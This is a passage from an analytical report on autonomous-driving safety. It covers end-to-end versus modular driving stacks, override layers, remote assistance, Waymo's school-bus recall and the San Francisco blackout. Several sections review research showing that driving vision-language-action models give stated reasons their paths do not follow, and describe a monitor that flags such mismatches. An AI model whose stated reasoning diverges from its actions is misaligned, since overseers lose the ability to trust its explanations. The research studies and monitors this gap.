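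Closed-loop results are also an imperfect standard. Dauner and colleagues point out that recorded vehicles behave too aggressively because they don't react to the car being tested, while vehicles that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) are unrealistically passive. nuPlan also gives planners perfect perception, so it cannot test how a planner handles a real detector's errors. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends reporting at least one score from real recordings together with one closed-loop test in which other traffic reacts.

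Scores also become less informative as components improve. Wang and colleagues tested eight planners on NAVSIM's collision measure. All eight scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100, and their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak correlation partly to a ceiling effect. To tell such high-scoring planners apart, engineers need many more recordings of the rare scenes in which the planners fail, such as people stepping out from behind parked vans.

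## Whether end-to-end learning removes interface hazards or hides them

An end-to-end driving system has fewer separate parts for engineers to evaluate, which its developers consider an advantage. In Uber's test vehicle, as in the bicycle example, much of the trouble arose at a hand-written interface between the software that labelled and tracked objects and the software that predicted their paths. A network that learns the whole task has no such interface. Critics respond that the network must still carry information from its cameras to its steering, and that it relies on assumptions along the way that nobody wrote down.

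### What joint training removes

Tesla gave up its modular stack, even though it was easier to debug. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, explained why in a conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). He called the interface between perception and planning "very ill-defined" and said that it can lose critical information and that engineers struggle to pass uncertainty through it. Suppose a detector is 60% sure that a shape beside a parked van is a person. If it reports pedestrians only above 70%, the planner receives nothing. With a lower threshold, the planner receives a box that looks as certain as any other. A single network can slow down a little in response to the uncertainty. A modular stack could also pass on the 60%, but somebody has to decide what the planner should do with it.

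Elluswamy also argued that people cannot write good rules for many of the trade-offs in driving. One of his examples is a car that crosses into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. A rule-based planner needs a set penalty for each option, whereas a network can learn the balance from human drivers. Another argument is that branching code takes longer to process some scenes than others, while a single network takes the same time for each, so engineers are less likely to face a planner that treats an outdated position as current.

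Waymo's stack is more structured, but the company agrees that hand-written interfaces lose information. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. According to the same article, the British company Wayve, which trains one network for the whole task, argues that such a network adapts more easily to new cities and driving conditions.

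Joint training also changes what perception learns. In a modular stack, engineers usually train the detector to match hand-drawn boxes, so the training loss can penalise missing a distant parked car as heavily as missing a child at the kerb. In joint training, they compare the planned path with the desired path and pass the error back through every layer, so perception improves most where its errors make the driving worse. Researchers who manually weight detection errors by their consequences are trying to get the same effect.

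Later stages can also learn to correct errors from earlier ones. If perception places pedestrians 20 centimetres too far to the left at night, a planner that trains on its output can compensate. But the planner then depends on the error, much as the planner in the earlier example was tuned to detector A.

Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo points out, in the Understanding AI article, that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, not an architecture. A hybrid stack can therefore be end-to-end, and Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one. Its parts exchange learned descriptions of the scene that people cannot read, but they also produce explicit objects and road layouts that other software can check. The practical dispute is therefore about how much of the information passed between parts should be human-readable.

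### The Uber fault in an end-to-end driver

If an end-to-end driver had been in control in Tempe, the rule that discarded an object's history when its label changed would not have existed, because the network would not need labels to drive. Neither would the rules that unknown objects stand still and that bicycles follow the lane. Elluswamy speaks of giving a network about 30 seconds of video, longer than the 5.6 seconds the woman was in the radar's view. A network that used that history well could have detected something moving steadily sideways and slowed down.

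An end-to-end network could also learn each of these faults. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of input amounts to about two billion tokens (small units of data), which the network has to reduce to roughly two, the next steering and acceleration. It learns to keep the information that helped in training. Few recordings show a person pushing a bicycle across a main road at night, and most things with wheels travel along the lane, so the network might learn the same expectation that Uber's engineers wrote as a rule.

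The network might also learn to drop hidden objects from its memory. Suppose that in 99 of 100 recordings, a pedestrian who disappears behind a parked van for more than a second does not step out in front of the car. The network can then lower its average error by forgetting hidden people after a second. When a pedestrian does step out, the car reacts as if it had not seen them before.

Engineers can test for an assumption inside a network once they think of it. For example, they can hide a simulated pedestrian for half a second, one second and two seconds, and check whether the car still slows down. But nothing prompts them to run the test, whereas Uber's rule about labels was in the code, where a reviewer could have read it and objected.

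An end-to-end driver is also harder to repair without affecting its other behavior. Uber changed one rule to make its software keep an object's earlier positions. To repair a learned memory, engineers would add examples of people who reappear and retrain the network, altering weights that it uses for everything else. Investigators would also have less evidence. The NTSB could reconstruct the label and forecast for each moment, but an end-to-end driver produces such a record only if engineers train it to.

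An end-to-end network would not have removed some of Uber's faults. If Uber had still suppressed the network's braking commands for one second, left Volvo's system off and put only one operator in the car, a late decision by the network could have had the same result.

### Assumptions that move into the training data

Elluswamy says engineers can inspect an end-to-end network through its other outputs, which can include a 3D picture of occupied space, a list of objects, or an explanation in plain language. He calls all of these auxiliary, since only the control actions drive the car. An engineer can therefore see a correct picture of a pedestrian on the screen without knowing whether the car's path depends on it.

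Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, is among the main critics of end-to-end learning. Tesla had presented its network as free of "glue code", the hand-written code that connects modules. Two Mobileye executives, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), reply in *Autonomous decisions* that engineers still write such code when they prepare the training data. For example, human drivers often roll through stop signs, so Tesla had to remove those recordings. Whoever writes the filter decides what counts as stopping, and a mistake in the filter becomes part of how the car drives. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz think such bugs are harder to find than bugs in the driving software, which engineers already have methods for finding.

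Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also doubt that a company can eliminate rare failures just by collecting more data. They imagine a system that fails once in a million hours because of 1,000 rare situations, each occurring once in a billion hours. A fleet of a million cars, each driving an hour a day, meets one of these situations a day. To make failures ten times rarer, the company has to fix 900 of them, which the two expect to take about three years if every repair works and none creates a new failure. Under their own assumptions, it would take a little over six years, because the fleet meets the remaining situations less often as the company fixes the others. They admit that nobody knows how rare situations are distributed.

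Structured stacks also have rare failures, but Mobileye claims that removing them takes less data. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), by the same two researchers, describes cases in which end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples. A detector can learn to recognize tractors from any tractor in view, while a network that learns only from steering and braking needs examples of tractors in the car's way. Training the network to output objects as well as a path partly addresses this, and Elluswamy also mentions this kind of auxiliary training.

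### Right action, wrong reason

Training data can also teach a network to do the right thing for the wrong reason. In shortcut learning, the network exploits a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has little to do with the task. In causal confusion, a related error, it treats something that accompanies an action as the cause of that action. For example, if a camera can see the dashboard brake light, a network might learn to brake when the light is on, because the light is on in every recording of a driver braking.

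The nuScenes planner that scored well without seeing the road was taking a shortcut of this kind. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) looked for similar shortcuts in models that process both images and text, training them on about 50,000 samples from nuPlan's real drives. The full version received camera images and a text giving the car's speed, recent movement and route, and wrote out its reasoning before producing a path. Other versions lacked one or more of these. The scores below, from 0 to 100, come from non-reactive closed-loop tests over 3 seconds.

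| Version | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|
| Images, text and reasoning | 92.4 |
| Text only, with no images and no reasoning | 92.5 |
| As the first, but with a contradictory decision inserted into the reasoning | 92.2 |
| Images and reasoning, without the text | 79.2 |

The version without images drove as well as the one with them, partly because the test covers only 3 seconds, and a car that carries on as before rarely gets into trouble in that time. The last row is also weak evidence by itself, since any driver would do worse without knowing the car's speed or route.

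Their tests with false information are more telling. Song and colleagues gave one model a false speed reading in which the car was drifting sideways at a tenth of its forward speed, although the images showed no drift. The end of the planned path moved by 5.9 metres on average, more than twice as far as the false drift would have carried the car. Then they mirrored the car's recent movement, so that a history of moving left became one of moving right. In every case they inspected, the written reasoning still described the scene correctly, but the path followed the false history.

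In effect, the model worked as if the text about the car's own motion was always right. Nobody wrote this assumption down, so a company that buys a speed sensor for such a car has no requirement against which to compare the sensor's errors.

### When the stated reason and the path disagree

Some newer driving models, called vision-language-action models, write a reason such as "slow down for the pedestrian" before they plan a path. The text could serve as a readable interface inside the network, but only if the path depends on it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that in some designs the text and the path come from the same visual features and the path does not explicitly depend on the text. These designs are used because writing out long reasoning takes too much time for real-time driving.

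In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's planned path depends on its stated reasoning. In four models (AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo), they kept the images the same and edited the model's own reasoning, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right". They measured how far the path moved, subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording, and compared the result with the change when they blanked the cameras.

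Alpamayo 1.5 responded most consistently to changes in the text's meaning, but its largest response was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. AutoVLA and ORION responded by about 3% on average to changes in meaning, but by about 16% when the researchers deleted the text or replaced it with filler.

Blanking the cameras is an extreme change to compare the edits with. In Alpamayo 1.5, the strongest edit moved the end of the path by 2.1 metres on average, beyond the effect of rewording. That is a large shift if the edit reversed a nudge within the lane, but a small one if it changed a stop into an instruction to drive on.

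Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited path went to the side that the model had stated. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes, and Alpamayo 1.5's in 71 of 155. Together, the two tests show that AutoVLA's paths agree with its reasoning but hardly depend on it. This may be because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could shape both the text and the path. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that the stated reason produced the action.

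The low figure for Alpamayo 1.5 may be misleading because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended, which on a bend depends largely on the road. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a case in which the model wrote that it would nudge left around a rubbish bin. The path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading because the road curved right. Relative to the lane, however, the car had moved left as the model had written, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it.

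Yu and colleagues therefore hand-labelled 150 pairs of reasoning and path from Alpamayo 1.5, using simulations NVIDIA had reconstructed from real drives. They judged 50 of the written reasons unreliable, 43 of them because they relied on something the camera images did not support. In 26 of the other 100 pairs, the path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched the reasoning. They chose scenes for variety, so these are not rates for ordinary driving.

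This disagreement could serve as a warning. Yu and colleagues built a monitor in which a language model compares the stated manoeuvre with the path and the lane. The best version caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised four false alarms. It was less precise at detecting danger, flagging seven of the nine unsafe paths but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. The other two unsafe paths matched the stated manoeuvre, so even a perfect consistency check would have passed them. The monitor also relies on a detailed lane map, which adds an interface to a car that might otherwise drive without such a map.

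Training may widen the gap between reasons and actions. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. The paths often came closer to the human driver's while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. When they also rewarded reasoning that was coherent and fitted the scene, the model responded 1.6 times as strongly to rare, artificially altered scenes as a leading existing model did. They acknowledge that a model could still give consistent reasons while computing its path in some other way.

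These experiments all used research models with published weights. They show that a readable explanation can be a poor guide to what a network is doing, but not how large the gap between the two is in Tesla, Wayve or Waymo cars.

### The interfaces that remain

Even a pure end-to-end driving system has to exchange information with sensors and brakes, and most real ones connect to much more. Each connection relies on an assumption that can fail.

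| Interface | Assumption that may be false |
|---|---|
| Sensors | The cameras see what they saw in training, from the same position |
| Route and map | The stored lane edge is correct |
| Vehicle controls | The brakes respond as they did in the training cars |
| Rule-based safety layer | The network drives as it did when engineers tuned the layer |
| Slow reasoning model | Its advice still applies when it arrives |
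| Remote staff | The person sees the scene as it is |

The slow reasoning model is a recent addition. Waymo runs a vision-language model beside a faster system that fuses the sensor data. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes are clear, the slower model can prompt the car to turn round. If that took 2 seconds, a car at 15 metres per second would travel 30 metres and might pass the last place to turn. Mobileye is also adding a slower layer for contextual reasoning above its immediate driving decisions, according to Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*.

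#### A safety layer and a new network

An override layer checks the network's plan and steps in if the plan breaks a rule. In an invented example, the layer calculates how hard the car would have to brake to stop before the nearest obstacle. If the required braking exceeds 3.5 m/s², it orders full braking at 6 m/s². The layer takes half a second to act. The first version of the network brakes at 2.5 m/s² when it approaches a queue of stopped cars, so the layer never interferes in normal driving.

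Engineers then train a second version on recordings of brisker drivers. It brakes later, at 4 m/s², and stops 2 metres behind the queue, so from 15 m/s it starts to brake 30 metres away. The car reaches the layer's limit at 32 metres, so the layer now brakes hard at every queue, and a vehicle behind may hit the car. Raising the limit stops this, but it also delays the layer's response when the network has missed the queue.

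| Layer's limit | Layer acts at | Second version approaching a queue | If the network misses the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m/s² | 32 m | Full braking every time | Stops 6 m short |
| 4 m/s² | 28 m | No interference | Stops 2 m short |
| 4.5 m/s² | 25 m | No interference | Hits it at 14 km/h |

A limit of 4 m/s² suits the second version at this speed. At 10 m/s, however, it would let the car hit the queue at 11 km/h if the network failed to detect the queue, because the half-second delay takes up more of the shorter distance. The old limit would still work at that speed without interfering with the new network. The engineers need a limit that varies with speed, and they can find it only by testing the layer together with the network. Both versions of the network stop safely on their own, and the layer meets its specification.

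If engineers train the network in a simulator with the safety layer switched on, the layer prevents some of the collisions from which the network would have learned to brake earlier. The network may then come to depend on a safeguard that was meant to be independent of it.

### Weighing the developers' positions

Waymo makes the strongest claim against pure end-to-end driving. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that such systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Waymo has driven more than 200 million driverless miles, so its judgement deserves weight. But it has not published the comparison, and as Axios points out, the standards it recommends favour a company with a long head start.

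Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the onboard layer that checks every proposed path as independent. That depends on where the layer gets its information. In the company's 2025 account, the same model produces both the path and the explicit objects that make checking possible. If that model fails to detect a pedestrian, the check may miss the pedestrian too, a common-cause failure. Neither account explains whether the layer has its own perception.

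Waymo's readable objects also cover only part of what passes between its modules. Understanding AI explains that engineers can compare the sensor module's objects with those in the scene, which is a useful test. But the planner also receives learned descriptions, and a correct list of objects does not show that these descriptions are sound.

In *Are we on the edge of a ChatGPT moment for autonomous driving?*, Mobileye calls end-to-end learning "neither necessary nor sufficient". Yet the company's Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz accept that a hand-defined description of the scene loses information, and suggest adding a subsystem that skips it. *Compound AI* describes how Mobileye keeps its formulas for safe distances, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, outside what the network learns. This has the clear advantage that anyone can read and criticise the formulas, but they still depend on perception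 to supply positions and speeds.

Other companies are moving towards the same middle ground. Pratik Agarwal of General Motors, in an article also called *Compound AI*, argues for keeping end-to-end learning while restoring structure where it matters most. Wayve's own diagram of its network includes a "safety expert sub-system", although Understanding AI could not find out what it does. Both sides also have motives other than safety. Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who analysed the Cruise crash, notes in Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that end-to-end learning lets companies employ fewer people to label objects and write connecting code.

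On present evidence, end-to-end training removes the hazards that come from hand-written rules about what one module passes to another. It also creates learned assumptions that are harder to find, and experiments on shortcuts give a fair idea of what these look like. A hybrid system makes some of these assumptions checkable but adds new interfaces, such as the one between the network and its override layer. No developer has publicly shown whether this trade-off makes a car safer.

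### Evidence that would decide the question

To test fairly whether end-to-end learning removes interface hazards or hides them, researchers could train a modular, a hybrid and an end-to-end stack on the same data, with the same sensors and computing power, and drive them in closed loop through the same scenes. The scenes should include disturbances that expose interface faults, such as a pedestrian who vanishes for a second, a false speed reading or a late camera image. If the end-to-end stack hit fewer people under these disturbances, and not just on average, the case that end-to-end learning removes the hazards would be much stronger. Comparing the crash rates of Waymo and Tesla would not settle the question, because their cars also differ in sensors, maps and streets.

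Developers could also publish how many scenes a network handled before a repair but fails afterwards. Elluswamy describes replaying old failures with Tesla's newer networks to see whether they now handle them, but does not give this figure. If repairs seldom break anything else, it matters less that nobody can read the network's assumptions. If they often do, each update would need a new safety argument for the whole car.

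Models that explain themselves need to be tested on larger samples. With seven unsafe paths among 26 mismatches, the true share could plausibly lie between about 12% and 48%, and a safety argument would need a narrower range from scenes that represent ordinary driving. For override layers, the most useful record would be a log of every intervention, sorted by network version and by whether the intervention was needed. A jump in needless interventions after an update would reveal a conflict like the one in the invented example, possibly before it caused a rear-end collision.

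## Remote assistance and fleet operations as part of the control system

Whatever its design, a driverless car sometimes meets a scene that its software cannot resolve and contacts a remote assistant, who may be in another country. The company that runs the cars also chooses their software, collects them when they get stuck, and decides when to suspend the service. An STPA treats the remote assistants and the company's staff as controllers, who, like the car's planner, can act on an incorrect picture of the situation or on late feedback.

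### What happens when a car asks for help

Much of what the public knows about remote assistance in the United States comes from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. It draws on replies from seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. A request for assistance begins when the ADS cannot proceed or is unsure how to. A remote worker, whom Waymo calls an agent, then gives guidance, approval or clarification while the ADS continues to steer, brake and accelerate.

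Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote agents respond to specific requests from the car rather than monitoring it continuously, and that the ADS can use or reject their answers. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that a Waymo car typically proceeds once it has the advice.

The companies have disclosed little about what remote assistants see. Zoox refers to visual and audio information and acknowledges that this information may be out of date. Waymo tests its agents for colour blindness and spatial recognition, which suggests that the agents work from images.

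In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers and brakes the car. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour (16 km/h). Waymo says that its agents never steer or drive. But The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the company's Event Response Team, which handles crashes and safety incidents, can move a stopped vehicle, so the team can do more than answer questions.

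The distinction matters most when there is a delay. If images take 0.3 seconds to reach a remote driver and commands take 0.3 seconds to return, a car at 16 km/h travels 2.7 metres in that time, before counting the driver's own reaction. Senator Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says that nobody has established an equivalent limit for remote assistance. The companies gave these one-way delays:

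| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | None listed |
| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 ms | None listed |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | None listed |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | None listed |
| Zoox | None listed | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |

When a stopped car sends a yes-or-no question, these delays are small compared with the seconds a person needs to read it and look at the scene. If a child steps off the kerb after the person answers, the ADS has to respond on its own.

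Several companies told Markey that if a car cannot reach its remote staff in time, it will seek a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over. Markey's office points out that this assumes the car can pull over without the guidance it requested. A car that has stopped because it cannot determine whether to enter a junction may have nowhere to pull over.

### Staff numbers and spare capacity

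As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at a time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. The 70 include the Event Response Team, so fewer may be free for ordinary questions. Waymo has four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. About half of the agents are in the Philippines, according to the company's letter to Markey, quoted in Futurism. Those agents need a local driving licence but not an American one. None of the other six companies uses remote staff overseas.

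All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars request help. Without that rate, the ratio of cars to agents is a poor guide to spare capacity. Assuming 30 seconds per answer, an agent with 43 cars would be continuously busy if each car requested help once every 21.5 minutes. If each car did so once every two hours, the agent would be busy 18% of the time and could absorb a fivefold rise in requests, but not a sixfold one. Markey wants the request rate because it would show how autonomous the cars are, and a safety engineer would also want to know how high it rises on the worst day.

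### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a loading school bus after an agent mistakenly answered "No" to the car's prompt, "is this a school bus with active signals?"

The prompt combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. An agent who could not see the signals clearly might also choose it. The NTSB has not said why the agent gave that answer, or what other answers the screen offered. Two separate questions, each with a "can't tell" option, would have given the car more information about what the agent knew.

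The agent's view may have been poor. According to the NTSB, the bus was in the far lane on the other side of the road, and three vehicles drove through the lane between it and the Waymo car. They could have briefly hidden the signals. A fourth vehicle passed on the car's other side before the agent replied. Someone who saw this traffic might have inferred that the bus was not loading. But the morning was clear, and the stop arms were on the side of the bus that faced the car.

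Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information. Neither a foreign licence nor a slow connection seems likely to explain the error. The agent worked in Novi, Michigan, and Waymo's policy on foreign licences applies to its overseas staff. The car had already stopped for the bus when it sent the question, and the bus's arms were still out when the car drove away, so a delay of a fraction of a second would probably have made no difference.

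After the reply, the ADS and the agent were both working from the same error, that no active school bus signal prevented the car from going. The companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and Waymo said in its reply to him that the ADS could reject a suggestion. This protection works when the ADS has its own evidence against the advice, such as a pedestrian visible in the lane when an agent tells the car to move on. It is much weaker when the ADS requests help with a question it can't resolve, since it then has little basis for judging the reply.

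Waymo calls the remote agent's message advice, but in Austin it had the effect of a command to release the brakes. In an STPA, the unsafe control action would be "the agent answers 'No' while a school bus is loading and the car is waiting", and preventing it would become a constraint on the prompt, the images and the agent's training. A second agent would help only if the two made mistakes for different reasons, which is less likely when both see the same images and wording.

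The ADS could also treat the two answers differently, accepting "Yes" at once but acting on "No" only if its own cameras showed no flashing lights or extended arms. The rule is stricter for "No" because a wrong "No" sends the car past children who may be crossing, whereas a wrong "Yes" only makes the passengers wait briefly. The car would sometimes have to wait until the bus left, but buses soon move on from a stop.

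These suggestions rest on a preliminary account, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

### The recall and the fault it fixed

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for another reason, which the company described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The ADS is designed not to impede priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the ADS sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove off to clear the road while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

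The software already had features for keeping out of the way, and they had not caused this behaviour before. The prediction change exposed a conflict between two reasonable rules: stop for a school bus, and avoid holding one up. A team that tested the new prediction method only against recorded traffic could have found it more accurate and still missed the conflict. Waymo's remedy prioritises staying stopped while the bus has its lights flashing or its arm extended. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December.

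The event in Austin happened about two months after the update. The remedy described in the filing removes a reason for the car to drive off on its own, but it does not stop an agent's wrong answer from sending the car past the bus. In the same release, Waymo made other improvements to behaviour around school buses, which the filing does not describe.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus violations happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements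 and had received no citations since March 2026.

That reply is encouraging but incomplete. The period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A citation also requires someone to see the violation. Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, whereas the Atlanta reports depend on chance observers, as Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Data on how often Waymo's cars met a loading school bus after March, and how often they stayed stopped, would be much better evidence than the absence of citations.

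Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and the other five vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were ordinary passenger vehicles. Koopman nevertheless estimates, in what he calls a back-of-the-envelope analysis, that Waymo's record at school buses is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. He also reports that only 2% of the drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras reoffend. A fine changes one driver's behaviour, whereas a fleet keeps making the same mistake until the company finds it and releases a fix. The fix may not work, but it can reach thousands of cars in less than two weeks.

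### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and left traffic signals dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and may also ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo adopted this check "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, and it had worked during smaller outages.

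The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing in March 2026 that they had managed the early stages of the outage without many problems, The Voice of San Francisco reports. As the outage went on into the evening, the cars met more dark junctions and sent more requests for confirmation. The requests came in a spike, the agents fell behind, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer.

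At a state hearing in January, Waymo's representative withheld the number of stalled cars as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company later gave the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, a count of 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, and city officials made this figure public at the March hearing. Each stoppage lasted at least two minutes, as Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. City records that Fast Company examined also show nearly 1,600, according to a summary by Futurism.

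SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure counts stops rather than cars. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the outage zone between noon and 11 p.m., which makes about two long stops per car. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and city emergency workers did this themselves at least twice.

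Neither number shows how many stops the backlog caused. A car can stand still for two minutes in an ordinary traffic jam, and the outage caused many of those, so dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate for dark signals. Waymo also hasn't said how many of the crossings needed an agent's answer.

### A queue of requests

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Waymo. Forty agents who take 30 seconds per request can answer 80 requests a minute. A fleet of 400 cars meets 200 dark signals a minute, so each moving car meets one every two minutes. If the cars ask for confirmation at 20% of the signals, the agents receive 40 requests a minute and are busy half the time. If the cars ask at 50%, the agents receive 100 requests a minute, and the backlog initially grows by 20 a minute.

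The backlog is limited because waiting cars meet no new signals. When 80 cars are standing still, the other 320 meet 160 signals a minute and send 80 requests, which is as many as the agents can answer. Each car then waits about a minute for an answer. The delay becomes much worse if the agents also need longer for each answer, perhaps because the junctions have filled with traffic and are harder to judge.

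| Share of dark signals at which cars ask | Time per answer | Cars standing still | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 s | 19 | 30 s |
| 20% | 60 s | 36 | 1 minute |
| 50% | 30 s | 80 | 1 minute |
| 50% | 60 s | 240 | 6 minutes |

These averages ignore requests that arrive in bunches. Slower answers alone would raise the number of stopped cars from 19 to 36, and more frequent questions alone would raise it to 80. Together they would stop 240 of the 400 cars. In a real city, response times and question frequency would tend to rise together, because stationary cars block junctions and make them harder for the remaining cars and agents to interpret.

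In contract terms, the cars' rule at a dark signal assumes that an agent will answer soon, and the agents can guarantee this only while the request rate stays below their capacity. A test with one car at one dark signal would confirm that the check works, and it would still work with ten cars. The assumption fails when the same event prompts hundreds of cars to ask at once. Engineers can find this common-cause failure only by considering the whole fleet and its staff.

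According to a commentary published by Stanford CIS, a law school centre, the cars could not have received any remote assistance if the power cut had also brought down wireless communications. Having more agents would not have helped.

### Fewer questions or more agents

Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who co-led the March hearing, called on Waymo to expand its staff and be able to bring in many more people in an emergency. Waymo has focused on reducing how often its cars request assistance. Wang reports that Jain told supervisors the company can now alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, so that a car at a dark traffic signal doesn't need to contact an agent.

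Waymo's approach does better in the queue example. In the worst case, doubling the agents to 80 would cut the number of stopped cars from 240 to 80. Keeping the original 40 agents but having cars request remote assistance at only 20% of signals would cut it to 36. Extra agents are also hard to find at short notice, whereas a message can reach every connected car at once.

But the confirmation check can catch perception errors. Suppose a car approaches a working red light with a low sun behind the signal and perceives the light as dark. Under the old rule, the car might ask an agent, who could tell from the cross traffic that the signal was working. If the car has been told that there is an outage in the area, it may stop, take its turn and drive through the red light. The message should therefore cover only the streets without power and lapse when the power returns. On 20 December, the utility's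 estimates of when it would restore power were too optimistic, so the company cannot simply set an expiry time in advance.

Waymo could show how much protection it gave up by publishing how often an agent's answer at a dark traffic signal differed from what the car would have done alone. If the two differed once in 10,000 requests, usually because the agent was too cautious, the loss of protection would be small. If agents often stopped cars from entering busy junctions, the company would need another safeguard.

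### Releases, field crews and the power to suspend service

Other staff approve software releases, which can improve or worsen the behaviour of every car in the fleet within weeks. Waymo's August 2025 release reached most of its fleet in mid-September. The company's monitoring picked up a car passing a school bus on 22 September, but the company only later identified this as the first known case of the fault.

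Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, after noticing that such events were becoming more frequent. On 30 October, 38 days after the first event, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. The company then took 12 days to install it across the fleet. A gradual rollout limits the damage if a fix is itself faulty, but cars still waiting for it keep the old fault. Waymo knows of 12 citations linked to this behaviour, the last on 14 November, when the rollout was nearly complete.

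Waymo could have reduced the risk sooner by keeping its cars off the road. The Austin school district asked it to stop operating during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. Koopman argues that people outside the company should have a part in such decisions, and that Waymo had milder options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or avoiding buses whose positions appear in tracking apps.

Waymo's representative told the San Francisco hearing that its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers in that city. If the company's figure is roughly right, moving trips from robotaxis to human drivers could increase injuries overall. But in Austin, a pause of a few hours on school days would give up only a small part of that benefit, and the cars' good average record did not extend to school buses.

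Waymo kept its San Francisco service running for hours during the power outages. By 5:46 p.m. on 20 December, Mayor Daniel Lurie was texting Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo announced a little after 7 p.m. that it was suspending service (Mission Local, 2025). In Fortune (2025), Koopman blamed the company's management of its operations rather than the cars, and said that Waymo should have suspended the service earlier.

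Waymo's managers had reasons to wait, since their protocol was to let passengers finish their trips and the utility had forecast that power would return sooner than it did. In STPA terms, they had a false belief about how long the outage would last. They could have followed a rule that did not depend on a forecast, such as accepting no new trips in an area when the average wait for an agent exceeds one minute. Passengers already in a car could still have finished their trips.

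Suspending a service can itself cause harm when every car leaves service at once. If hundreds of cars had headed for the depots together, they would have added to the jams on the way. Waymo instead told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves. An ordinary trip back to the depot that is safe for one car requires a schedule and enough places to park when a whole fleet makes it.

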